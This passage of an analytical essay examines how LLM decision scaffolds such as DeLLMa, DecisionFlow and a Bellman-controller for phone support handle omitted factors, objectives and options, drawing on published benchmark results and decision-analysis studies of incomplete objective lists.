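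The third step produces utilities. The code draws states at random according to their probabilities and pairs each one with every option. One item might be, for example, "plant apples, in a year of continued drought, minor disruptions and rising avocado prices". The main experiments used 64 sampled states per option. The model ranks the items in batches of 32, and consecutive batches share some items. A full ranking of 32 items gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairwise comparisons. A variant uses only the model's top choice from each batch, which gives 31.

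A Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns the comparisons into numbers. It gives each item i a utility uᵢ and assumes that

P(i ranks above j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)).

Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the observed comparisons most probable. Two items with equal utilities should each win half the time. If one beats the other in three comparisons out of four, with no other evidence about either, their utilities differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

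The method therefore measures how reliably the model prefers one item to another, which may differ from how much better the preferred item is. A model that can compare numbers will always rank a $50,000 harvest above both a $49,000 harvest and no harvest at all. Comparisons with other items give some information about the sizes of these gaps, but the fitted gaps are not guaranteed to be proportional to the differences in money. This is a weakness because an expected-utility calculation depends on the relative sizes of the gaps.

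In the fourth step, the code averages each option's utilities over the sampled states and returns the option with the highest average. It doesn't need to weight the utilities by probability, since more likely states already appear more often in the sample.

### Tracing a missing tariff

None of the six factors is a tariff. If a foreign government put a new tariff on American apples next year, more apples would stay on the domestic market and their price would fall. The farmer has some reason to consider this because, according to the summary in the prompt, high tariffs may already be holding back apple exports.

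The first step yields 729 states, each with a value for every listed factor. A tariff factor with three values would have made it 2,187, but the scaffold has no expected number of states to check against. In the second step, the code scales the ratings of each factor to add up to one, so no probability is left over to suggest that a factor is missing. In the third, the model ranks apples and avocados in states that don't mention a new tariff. It may rank apples slightly lower because the report is still in its prompt, but it can't value them differently with and without the tariff, because no two states differ in whether there is one. The fourth step averages the results of the third.

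Suppose, using invented numbers, that apples average 55 points over the listed states and avocados average 50. If the tariff has a probability of 0.2 and would take 40 points off apples, the expected score for apples is 55 − 0.2 × 40 = 47, so avocados are the better choice. DeLLMa would still recommend apples, by 55 to 50, because its arithmetic, though correct, leaves out the tariff.

The list can partly account for the tariff through the price of apples, which it includes. GPT-4 rated a fall in apple prices "somewhat unlikely", which came to 3/12, or 25%. If it had factored in the tariff and changed this rating to "likely", the probability would have risen to 5/14, or 36%. A coarse list does no harm if its numbers are right, but here the model must factor in the tariff while rating prices, and only a phrase in the report prompts it to do so. The list also has a single state for any decrease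 in price, so it doesn't distinguish a slight dip from a collapse.

GPT-4 could name tariffs as a factor, but the fixed list had no place for them. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also asked it an open question about which unknown factors would affect the choice. In the response they print in the longer preprint, GPT-4 listed labour costs, pests and disease, and global trade. Under trade it included increased tariffs, which it rated "unlikely".

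The stock experiment has something like a catch-all, a factor called "natural disasters and other 'black swan' events", which can have no impact, a minor impact or a major impact. GPT-4 rated a major impact "unlikely", which the scale converts to 2/11, an 18% chance of a major disaster within a month. It then ranked first an item in which such a disaster happens and the investor buys shares in the chipmaker AMD, explaining that this might mean higher risk but also higher reward. Bradley raised this difficulty about catch-all states.

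### The farming and stock experiments

Liu and colleagues made a decision problem from every combination of two or more of seven fruits, 120 in all. The correct answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. The stock problems had the same structure, with six companies and a fund that tracks the American stock market. The model received 24 months of prices and had to choose one investment to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December.

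The DeLLMa paper compares its method with three simpler ones: asking the model directly, asking five times and taking the most common answer, and a form of chain-of-thought prompting in which the model names the unknown factors, estimates their likelihoods, and then decides. The third comparison is the most informative because that method resembles DeLLMa up to the point where DeLLMa would have the model start ranking items.

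Liu and colleagues show most of these results as bar charts. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival scaffold, gives percentages for the same methods with GPT-4.

| Method | Farming: correct (%) | Stocks: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Most common of several answers | 27.5 | 25.8 |
| Chain of thought | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| DeLLMa, full rankings | 70.0 | 61.7 |
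| DeLLMa, top choices only | 66.7 | 62.5 |

Random guessing would score 30.4% on average, because most of the problems have three or four options. Several of the simpler methods did worse. Liu and colleagues think the model was following the tone of the report instead of accounting for how conditions might change. For instance, it chose grapefruit over apples because grapefruit prices were high after a bad winter, and gave little weight to the chance that they would fall.

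The paper's headline is an increase in accuracy of "up to 40%", which makes sense only as percentage points, since going from 27.5% to 70% more than doubles the accuracy. Liu and colleagues specify in their conference slides that the comparison is with the baseline prompting methods. The figure describes the most favourable case. Against chain of thought, the best of the simpler methods on farming, the gap is 32 points. The final paper also compares DeLLMa with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. On farming, o1-preview got 33.3% and DeLLMa's best result was 73.3%. That gap is exactly 40 points only by coincidence, as the headline figure was already in the February 2024 version.

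These scores are out of date, since the GPT-4 version is from November 2023 and the other models tested (Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and o1-preview) came out in 2024. DeLLMa's advantage may not have carried over even to the next GPT model. With GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues found that DeLLMa solved 27.5% of the farming problems using full rankings and 44.2% using top choices, while asking the model directly solved 50.8%. This isn't conclusive, because they were promoting a competing method and had little reason to tune DeLLMa for a new model, but it suggests that the original gap depended a good deal on the model.

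The 120 problems are also weaker evidence than 120 independent problems would be, because they all use the same seven fruits in the same year. A single ordering of the fruits by revenue determines every answer. The fruit with the highest revenue is the correct answer in all 63 problems that include it. A method that always picked that fruit when it was an option and guessed at random in the other 57 problems would score about 69%, almost the same as DeLLMa's 70%. One persistent mistake about one fruit could also lower a method's score below chance. The stock problems have the same structure and cover a single month. Tests on many different years would have been much more convincing.

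With four options, DeLLMa also took ten calls to GPT-4 and about forty times as much text as a direct question. That extra computation is trivial for a decision about a whole year's planting.

### What a correct answer meant

In every problem, the correct answer is the best of the options supplied. The farmer can't divide the ten acres between two fruits, and the investor can't keep the money, although Savage let Jones keep his in the car example. Liu and colleagues leave mixtures of options to later work. A method could get all 120 problems right and still give bad advice to a farmer who would do better with five acres each of two fruits.

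The scoring also has gaps. The farmer asks about profit, but the answer key uses price times yield, which is revenue. Labour costs, which GPT-4 brought up when asked openly, therefore can't affect the correct answer. The key also ignores the years that newly planted apple and avocado trees take to bear fruit, so next year's harvest from them would be nothing. Accuracy here measures agreement with a particular frame that omits things a farmer would ask about. Such gaps aren't unusual for a benchmark, and they don't make the comparison between methods unfair.

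Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the scaffold separately. To check the probabilities, they looked up what had happened to each factor and calculated the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. It was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3, where 0 is perfect. They call these results reasonable. When they replaced the true values with random ones, the average errors were 0.135, 0.113 and 0.157, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.09. Every model's real score is better than its random average, but by less than one standard deviation. With so few factors to score, the test can hardly separate skill from luck. It also doesn't count factors that a model left out, because there is no forecast to score.

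DeLLMa comes closest to testing omissions in one of its ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. This one used the farming problems with only 16 samples per option, which lowered GPT-4's score to 60.0% before any other change. Compared with that baseline, removing one factor at random lowered the score to 55.0%, or six fewer correct answers out of 120. Adding irrelevant or redundant factors lowered it to 56.7%. Making all the values of each factor equally likely, which discards the model's forecasts, lowered it to 58.3%, or two fewer correct answers. Claude 3 was more sensitive, with ten fewer correct answers when its forecasts were discarded.

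Liu and colleagues conclude that DeLLMa with GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 seems robust to poor or incomplete states. I would say only that it was robust to losing one item from this list. Fourteen of the 16 factors are each a change in the price or yield of one fruit, so a random deletion usually removes something like the yield of peaches, and the remaining factors still cover most of what determines revenue. The deletion test didn't cover the tariff, which was never on the list.

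In the last of these studies, which concerned the rankings, the researchers and five volunteers compared 412 pairs of items. The models agreed with them 65 to 68% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another (67%). That is a low standard, since people disagreed on a third of the pairs. The annotators saw the same descriptions as the models, so they had no more chance to consider an unlisted factor.

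Completeness therefore has to be tested separately from accuracy, even within this study. The chain-of-thought method let GPT-4 name its own factors, and in the printed example it listed a broader range than DeLLMa did, yet it solved little more than half as many farming problems as DeLLMa. Judging whether a list is complete requires another list to compare it with, which is how researchers have found objectives missing from chatbots' lists.

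### Where other scaffolds get their lists

In DecisionFlow, the rival scaffold, the model reads a written scenario and extracts the attributes that matter for each option, such as how badly each patient is injured. It rates how each attribute bears on that option, gives each attribute a weight, drops those with low weights, and combines the rest into a score for each option. Code or the model can pick the option with the highest score, and the model writes an explanation. Chen and colleagues tested DecisionFlow on DeLLMa's problems and on 200 medical triage scenarios in which the right answer depends on a stated principle, such as fairness.

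| | DeLLMa | DecisionFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The user lists them | The scenario supplies them, and the model writes them out |
| States or attributes | The model names factors and values, though the farming prompt lists the factors | The model extracts attributes from the scenario |
| Objective | The user's goal | A stated goal or principle, which the model turns into weights |
| Search for omissions | None | None, but a filter removes items |

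The filter makes DecisionFlow's problem with omissions somewhat worse. In the farming problems, it keeps only the three factors with the most impact on each fruit. This removes distractions, which may partly explain why DecisionFlow scored slightly higher than DeLLMa with GPT-4, at 74.5% on farming and 65.6% on stocks. But several small considerations can together outweigh a large one, and a filter that scores them one at a time will drop them all. When three annotators checked 80 cases step by step, they found the most errors in the scoring and filtering stage, partly because it had removed too much.

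Chen and colleagues also describe an omission at the first stage. In the scenario, one patient is ready for complex surgery, another has just arrived, and the instruction is to favour continuing care that has already begun. The model listed the patients' injuries and conditions but not whether treatment was under way, the one fact the instruction depended on. This error is easy to spot because the scenario includes that fact. If it didn't, the annotators would have had no reason to mark the extraction as incomplete.

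They argue that gathering information well is fundamental to the later reasoning, but their figures support this only modestly. They tried different combinations of models for extraction and reasoning on the triage problems. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B doing both, accuracy was 68.4%. Using GPT-4o for only the reasoning raised accuracy to 76.5%, and using it for both raised accuracy to 79.3%. Better reasoning therefore helped about three times as much as better extraction. This is likely because the scenarios are short and already contain the relevant facts, so even a small model can find most of them. A real farmer or company has to collect those facts first, so extraction could easily matter more than reasoning there.

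*LAMDA* ("Large Language Model as Decision Analyst") has a model draw an influence diagram from a text. The diagram's nodes are decisions, uncertain events and objectives, and its arrows show which of them affect which. It could record that drought affects yields and yields affect prices, whereas DeLLMa treats the three as independent. The arrows can't reveal a missing node, but they give a reader reason to ask what else affects each node, and asking this about the price of apples leads fairly quickly to tariffs.

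Causal Influence Prompting uses similar diagrams to make agents safer. The agent draws a diagram from its task description, consults it while acting, and revises it based on what happens, which gives the agent a chance to add something it had missed. Revision helps most when the agent acts in many small steps, and much less with a single decision like planting an orchard, where the missing factor may appear only after the trees are planted.

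### Reading the list

The best argument for these scaffolds is that they leave a written record. A user can look at the forecasts and utilities to find out why the model recommended an option, which Liu and colleagues call human auditability. If a model only answers "apples", the farmer can't tell whether it considered tariffs. A list of six factors takes a few seconds to read, and a farmer who exports apples will probably notice if tariffs aren't on it. The farmer can then add them and run the calculation again. This advantage doesn't depend on DeLLMa's accuracy scores.

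The record can also show that the model reached a right answer for bad reasons. In one published example, DeLLMa correctly chose apples over grapefruit, and the paper presents this as a success. The prompt's figures give current revenue of $4,636 an acre for apples and about $11,117 for grapefruit. But the model's top-ranked item was planting apples in a year when the price and yield of grapefruit both rise. Apples would earn more in such a year only if their price more than doubled. The model explained that apples had a stable yield and might go up in price, but it didn't mention the difference in revenue. The accuracy score counts the answer as correct, so only someone reading the record would find the problem.

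A reader can check only part of DeLLMa's work. Readers won't go through hundreds of comparisons or interpret a Bradley-Terry utility of 0.42. The explanation is also generated by the model, and may not describe how it arrived at the ranking. A short, neat list may also make readers less inclined to look for gaps. The participants in *Generating Objectives* recognised their missing objectives when they saw them, which suggests giving readers a second list to compare with the first. The DeLLMa study already had one in GPT-4's open-ended answer, which included trade and labour costs. Anyone who compared that answer with the six factors would have seen that these were missing.

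Before examining the list of factors, an audit should also check whether the prompt left out anything important. The farm report was 8,721 words long, and each model first condensed it to fewer than 700 for the prompt. Liu and colleagues proofread these summaries for factual errors, which would catch a false statement about apples but not an omission. The summary kept the tariffs, but if it had dropped them, a reader comparing the list of factors with the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

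## Chatbot lists of objectives compared with expert lists

DeLLMa takes its objective from the user, whereas *LAMDA* has the model supply the objectives. A mistake in the objectives can do more damage than a missing option or state, because a missing option removes one row of the table and a missing state removes one column, but a missing objective can change the value in every cell.

Suppose the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum over objectives:

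U(a,s) = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(a,s), summed over all the objectives i.

Here vᵢ(a,s) is how well option a does on objective i in state s, and wᵢ is that objective's weight. An agent that forgets objective j leaves the term wⱼ · vⱼ(a,s) out of every cell, so its expected utility for option a is off by wⱼ times the option's average performance on j. If all the options do equally well on j, the errors are equal and the ranking doesn't change, however important j is. The harmful omissions are objectives on which the options differ. As *Generating Objectives* points out, someone who overlooks an objective may also ignore the information that would tell the options apart. For example, an agent that hasn't listed privacy has no reason to find out whether the old server still gets security updates.

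### Fundamental and means objectives

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed value-focused thinking, a method in which people work out what they want and use that to create and compare options. He distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. The same objective can be either, depending on the person. For example, increasing their knowledge is a means objective for students who want only the pay rise it brings, but a fundamental objective for those who enjoy having the knowledge.

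Only fundamental objectives belong in the calculation, because including means objectives leads to double counting. In the server example, "back up and keep running" had an expected utility of 87.5. If the privacy risk of an old machine lowers this by 15 points, the option still scores 72.5, compared with 60 for "replace now". But if the agent lists both "protect customers' privacy" and "install security updates promptly", when the company cares about updates only because they protect privacy, it subtracts 15 points for each. The score falls to 57.5, and the agent wrongly replaces the machine. Adding every objective that comes to mind is therefore not a safe way to correct omissions.

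### Six published decisions

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert compared a chatbot's objectives with those that decision analysts had developed and defended in six papers. The decisions concerned evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, military energy use, cybersecurity planning, automated driving and early-stage drug development. Simon and Siebert avoided personal decisions because people's tastes differ too much for one list to serve as a standard.

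They gave the model two prompts for each decision. The simple prompt was a one-sentence request, such as a layperson might make, with an instruction to begin each objective with "maximize" or "minimize". They described the decisions in their own words to reduce the chance that the model would reproduce the published lists. The detailed prompt added an explanation of nine properties a good set of objectives should have and an instruction to give fundamental objectives rather than means objectives.

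The two researchers separately scored each of the twelve lists on all nine properties, from 1 (strongly disagree that the list has the property) to 7 (strongly agree). Their ratings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.927, and they settled differences by discussion or by taking the midpoint. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the scores. After one reviewer said that the objectives missing from a list were relatively unimportant, Simon and Siebert raised that list's completeness scores.

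| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Objectives are clear to everyone involved | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information to assess the options | 5 |
| Essential | Every objective is needed to find the best option | 3 |
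| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | Nothing that might reasonably affect the choice is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | People can judge performance on each objective separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

A reader can check the four high-scoring properties one objective at a time. Except for "essential", the low-scoring properties apply to the list as a whole. A user who reads the list line by line will therefore find most of it sensible, and may not notice that an objective is missing or repeated in different words.

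Four of the decisions scored between 1.5 and 3.5 for completeness, while military energy use and drug development scored between 5 and 6. Simon and Siebert suggest that the energy lists did well because the published objectives came from public documents, which the model had probably seen in training. If so, an agent will probably list objectives better for a decision that many people have written about than for one specific to a company.

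### What the lists left out

The building-evacuation lists were among the least complete, scoring 1.5 with either prompt. Each had 20 ungrouped objectives, but neither covered the risks to responders, the effects on friends and relatives, or the operation of the property. If two evacuation plans got everyone out equally quickly but one sent firefighters up to every floor, a table based on either list would give both plans the same value, however accurate its probabilities were.

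For automated driving, the simple prompt produced 20 objectives and the detailed prompt 15, but neither list covered speed or comfort. A calculation based on them would not penalize a car for driving slowly and braking hard. The lists also included "Minimize Response Time" and "Minimize False Positives and Negatives", which matter mainly because they make the car safer, so the total could count safety several times.

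The other lists also had ordinary gaps. The simple list for appraising soldiers omitted several objectives, including motivation, resilience and work ethic. Both drug-development lists left out the economic cost to society. In cybersecurity, the simple prompt produced many means objectives, which describe how to prevent incidents, but only one catch-all objective for the harm that incidents cause.

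### Better instructions and expert criticism

The detailed instructions helped little, raising only 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by half a point, and lowering six. Completeness improved for two decisions, soldiers and cybersecurity, and stayed at 1.5 for the evacuation list. The model also kept producing means objectives after being told not to. Simon and Siebert think this may be because decision analysts understand the distinction between means and fundamental objectives well but few other people use it, so the model had less to learn from.

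They then tried two further techniques on the cybersecurity and drug-development decisions. The first was a form of chain-of-thought prompting that added nine of Keeney's devices for thinking of objectives, such as making a wish list for an ideal option. The second was to criticise the model's first list and ask for a revision. The critic could say that two objectives overlapped, for instance, but could not say how to restate them. Such criticism takes expertise in value-focused thinking, so the result is partly the expert's work.

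| Property | Cybersecurity, detailed prompt | Cybersecurity, both techniques | Drugs, detailed prompt | Drugs, both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |

Simon and Siebert measured the overall improvement with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a score from one group is higher than a score from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, step-by-step prompting and criticism together clearly improved the lists, with a delta of 0.386. Delta was 0.167 for step-by-step prompting only and 0.231 for criticism only.

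Most of that improvement, however, came from shortening the lists. Together, the two techniques cut each list from 20 objectives to six, removing many of the means objectives. Completeness rose by one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drugs. Step-by-step prompting alone produced the same completeness scores, so the criticism did not improve completeness. An expert who told the model what was missing would have improved completeness more, but the expert would then have been writing the list.

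### How far the scores can be trusted

All the scored lists in the paper came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, although INFORMS's press release, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), names GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, except that Gemini gave shorter lists. Its six objectives for military energy use are concise, but they include neither cost nor the safety of personnel.

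The expert lists are also an imperfect standard. If the experts overlooked an objective, a model that overlooked it too would lose no points. The researchers knew which lists came from a chatbot, and they didn't score the experts' lists on the same scale, so we don't know whether those would have earned a 7. There is little sign that the researchers favored published lists they had helped write. Simon had co-written the energy paper and Siebert the drug paper, and they rated the model's lists most complete on those two decisions. Their scores were similar for three other decisions, taken from papers in other journals.

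Tests of newer models cover skills related to listing objectives, but not that skill itself. *EuroExec* (2026) reports that frontier models fall short of expert judgment on executive decisions, but it leaves the reasons to later work, so it is unclear whether missing objectives are one of them.

Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, comes closer by testing whether agents ask for missing facts. In 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, a simulated operator knows facts that are absent from the agent's request and records. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others sound similar but make no difference. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than chance at finding the facts that mattered. Their first plans were unworkable on 58 to 98% of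 the tasks when information was missing, compared with 5 to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

These models were far better at using information than at identifying what was missing, and the objective lists had the same weakness. The models would not necessarily write equally incomplete lists, though, because a missing fact about a nurse's working hours was unavailable to them, while nearly any model already has the information that firefighters can get hurt.

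### How many of their own objectives people miss

A chatbot's list can be worse than an expert's and still better than the user's own, since people forget nearly half of their own objectives. In the first of the studies behind that figure, from *Generating Objectives*, 62 business students listed what mattered to them in choosing a school. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of 28 and matched these to their own lists. On average they ticked 13.6, of which they had thought of only 6.0 themselves.

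More time made little difference. In the third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think and a reminder halfway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later called relevant. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

To test whether students ticked items on the master list just because they looked respectable, Keeney and his colleagues added an objective about mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned. Its rating was only 2.9, which suggests that the students were not approving everything. The students had also been generous in matching their own objectives to the master list, so the true gaps may be larger. But the studies didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

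Executives did no better than students. Keeney interviewed 12 leaders of the software business at Seagate, a disk-drive manufacturer, for about an hour each. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The executives named an average of 14.17 of them, or 36%, and only one named more than half.

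These percentages can't be converted into completeness scores from 1 to 7, and Simon and Siebert didn't score any lists by laypeople. The most direct evidence comes from Keeney, who wrote the paper on evacuation and reviewed the model's two lists for it. He commented that "both lists are better than most individuals could create," but that neither was fit for a good decision analysis, which should include only fundamental objectives.

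This is one expert's impression of two lists, but those lists had some of the lowest completeness scores in the study. If even they are better than most people's, a model with a low score did worse than specialists but may still have done better than the person asking. Models may not always do worse than specialists. Simon and Siebert cite a study by Waterfield and colleagues in which experienced teachers saw no significant difference in quality between educational goals written by special-education experts and those written by ChatGPT.

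Keeney's comparison probably holds best for public problems like evacuation, where few people have relevant experience. In a personal decision, the user knows things about their own life that the model lacks, and in a company the staff may know which customers are about to leave. A fair test would score lists from models and from ordinary people on the same scale. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing both kinds of input, with two benchmark case studies.

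### Warnings, targets and categories

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students who had just discovered gaps in their own lists why they had missed those objectives. About half said they had focused too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

Earlier data supported the first explanation. The researchers sorted the master list of objectives for choosing a business school into four categories and counted how many each student had thought of in each category. Students averaged 2.60 in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If they had missed objectives at random, the averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36. A student who forgot one objective had often forgotten others in the same category.

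The most useful experiment tested ways of getting people to add to a list. Researchers asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.39 on average and then received one of six requests. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and that the missing ones are just as important.

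| Request | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any under four category names | 3.56 |

Four out of five students added nothing without the warning, but most students in every group added something with it, and they rated the new objectives as highly as their original ones. Students given higher targets came up with more objectives. The category names did not reliably help more than the warning alone.

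Categories had mixed results elsewhere too. Doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic added 4.5 objectives to an initial 7.25 when they got a second attempt with category names. Business students who had categories from the start listed more objectives than those without (12.7 against 9.2), but missed just as many on the master list. Apparently they had split their objectives more finely instead of covering a wider range.

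These aids may not work on a language model. The warning helps people who stop at six or seven objectives because they think they have finished, but GPT-4o Mini usually went on to 20. A target could easily make the list worse, since a model told to add nine objectives can always produce nine more, and many of them may be means objectives. The model's omissions seem to come more from narrow thinking, so categories seem more likely to help. For an evacuation, one could ask separately about occupants, responders, relatives and the building's owner. However, whoever writes those categories has already done part of the work of identifying objectives.

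### Using a person's list and a model's list together

Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list before looking at the model's, so that it doesn't anchor them. Bond and colleagues found some support for this. Students who started with four sample objectives later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. The samples were mostly about reputation and may have kept the students' attention on that subject.

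The next step is to merge the two lists by hand. The model then improves the wording and measurability of each objective, and a person removes overlaps and means objectives before a final check of the whole list. Simon and Siebert demonstrate this on military energy use with a human list of nine objectives and a model's list of twelve. Six objectives appeared in both. They kept two more from the model's list and one from the human list, for a total of nine, which they later reduced to six. The example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it, because they made up the human list themselves and did not intend it to be good.

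The merging step can also omit objectives. The researchers dropped two objectives on the human list, domestic energy jobs and political friction, when they judged which unmatched objectives were essential. A government minister might have judged differently. Recording the rejected objectives would let the decision-maker restore them.

Means objectives that were rejected are also worth keeping because they help people think of options. People are about as bad at listing options as they are at listing objectives. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that decision-makers identified less than half of their options when the full set wasn't readily apparent. "Install security updates promptly" might prompt an agent to consider moving the customer data to a machine that still gets updates, even though this objective should not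 count alongside privacy in the server calculation.

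## A phone-support agent whose decisions are solved as a table

Simon and Siebert scored lists of objectives but didn't use them to make decisions, so we can't tell how much the gaps would have harmed decisions. The harm is easier to measure in customer support, where the phone either works at the end of a conversation or doesn't. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) used a standard algorithm instead of the model to make most of a phone-support agent's decisions. Among the agents it compared, leaving things out did far more damage than trying them in a poor order.

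The support cases come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays a customer who has no service, can't use mobile data or can't send picture messages, because of one or more faults such as airplane mode being on. The agent can look up the account and change account settings, but must ask the customer to do anything on the phone itself.

### From conversations to a policy

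The agent's wording differs in every conversation, but its next decision depends on only a few facts: the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, whether something like a locked SIM card prevents a fix, and which checks remain. Each check is a question or instruction that tests for one fault. Vatsa and Eiers call each combination of these facts a state. "Situation" is a clearer name, because Savage used "state" for a way the world might turn out, which here would be the set of faults on the phone.

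A table of options and outcomes covers one choice, while a Markov decision process covers a series of them. It lists the situations an agent can be in, the options in each, what each option costs, and how likely each option is to lead to each next situation. These probabilities depend only on the present situation, which must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. A policy assigns an option to every situation. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost and satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

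V(x) = the minimum over options a of [c(x,a) + Σ P(x′ | x,a) · V(x′)], summed over the possible next situations x′.

V(x) is the lowest expected cost of finishing from situation x, and c(x,a) is the immediate cost of option a. This is an expected-utility calculation with costs instead of utilities, and it too ranks only the listed options.

Vatsa and Eiers build the process from logged messages, using simple rules to convert each message into a situation. They then count how often each outcome occurred and solve for the policy that takes the fewest customer turns. A controller written in ordinary code carries out the policy by sending prepared messages and changing account settings. The language model writes a reply only when the situation doesn't determine what to send. Vatsa and Eiers call a model run this way a Bellman language model.

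The faults are hidden, so a full solution would also update a probability for each possible set of faults. In these tests, a fixed order of checks did about as well as two solvers that updated these probabilities.

### Three faults and six orders

Their worked example has eight past customers who couldn't send picture messages, and three possible faults.

| Check | Customers with the fault | Turns | Probability per turn |
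|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about travel (roaming is off while abroad) | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Network mode (the phone is set to 2G only) | 4 of 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

Each check fixes any fault it finds, and the conversation ends when no faults remain. The solved policy starts with the check that has the highest probability of finding a fault per turn. This rule is exact for one fault and approximate for several, but here it gives the best order.

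All eight customers answer the travel question, which takes 8 turns and is enough for the three whose only fault is roaming. The other five check airplane mode, which takes 5 more turns and is enough for one of them. The last four change the network mode, which takes another 8 turns, for a total of 21 turns.

The other five orders take 22 to 30 turns. In the worst order, the travel question comes last, so the six customers who need it spend four turns each and the other two spend three. That is nine more turns than the best order, or about one extra turn per customer.

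An agent that never asks about travel can't fix the problem for six of the eight customers. Its total number of turns still looks quite good, because the two remaining checks take three turns together. The eight customers therefore spend at most 24 turns, fewer than under the worst order that includes every check. A solver given only those two checks would put them in the best order and report no error.

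Minimizing turns alone would be a bad objective, since the controller could do that by hanging up immediately. To prevent this, Vatsa and Eiers have the controller close a conversation only when the customer reports that the problem is fixed, and hand the customer to a human only when the written policy allows it.

### Fourteen checks in the real workflow

The full workflow has 14 checks. This table gives results for one set of 114 picture-messaging tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small open-weight model, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model.

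| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the solved order and procedures in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Controller with Qwen, solved order | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller with Qwen, order in the troubleshooting guide | 103 | 4.0 |
| Controller with Qwen, random order | 97 | 6.5 |
| Controller with no model | 90 | 0 |
| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
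| Controller with Opus | 113 | 0.61 |

The solved order did no better than the guide's order and completed only five more tasks than a random order. Vatsa and Eiers attribute the large gain over Qwen alone to the controller making every relevant check before giving up. In 76 of its 83 failures on these tasks, Qwen handed over to a human when the controller would still have had something to try.

In one test conversation, Qwen found the airplane-mode and network faults but never asked about travel. It told the customer that it had no standard steps left, although its guide included the travel question. An agent can therefore fail to consider options listed in its prompt. The controller reduces this problem by going through the checks itself. It also blocks a premature handover up to three times per conversation and lists the remaining checks for the model.

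Opus had a different weakness, which was the order of its checks. Roaming was the most common fault, present in 74% of the picture-messaging tasks used for training, but in the training conversations Opus asked about travel only after seven other checks, two of them for faults that never occurred in those tasks. It still solved nearly everything on its own, because checking in a poor order wastes the customer's time but usually still finds the fault.

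A later version of the controller, using Qwen, solved 109 of 114 new tasks. Qwen alone solved 33, and Opus alone solved 110. The evidence is strongest for this benchmark, whose simulated customers may vary less than real ones. Controllers did not improve results on two retail benchmarks, where the agent alone solved most tasks.

### How accurate the probabilities need to be

Vatsa and Eiers also tested the calculation separately, in a simulated coding job with 46 possible situations and known probabilities. Opus read a one-page description and estimated the probabilities of each option's outcomes. An algorithm then solved the problem twice, first with these estimates and then with the true probabilities. Models also chose the options themselves.

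| Method of choosing | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Algorithm with the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Algorithm with the model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Model, quick judgment | 32.96 |
| Model, after reasoning | 32.21 |

The model's estimates were good enough to get the best result the table allowed, but the models' own choices took 8 to 10% longer. This supports the idea behind scaffolds like DeLLMa, which leave the final calculation to code. However, an older model made the reasoned choices, so a newer one might have done better.

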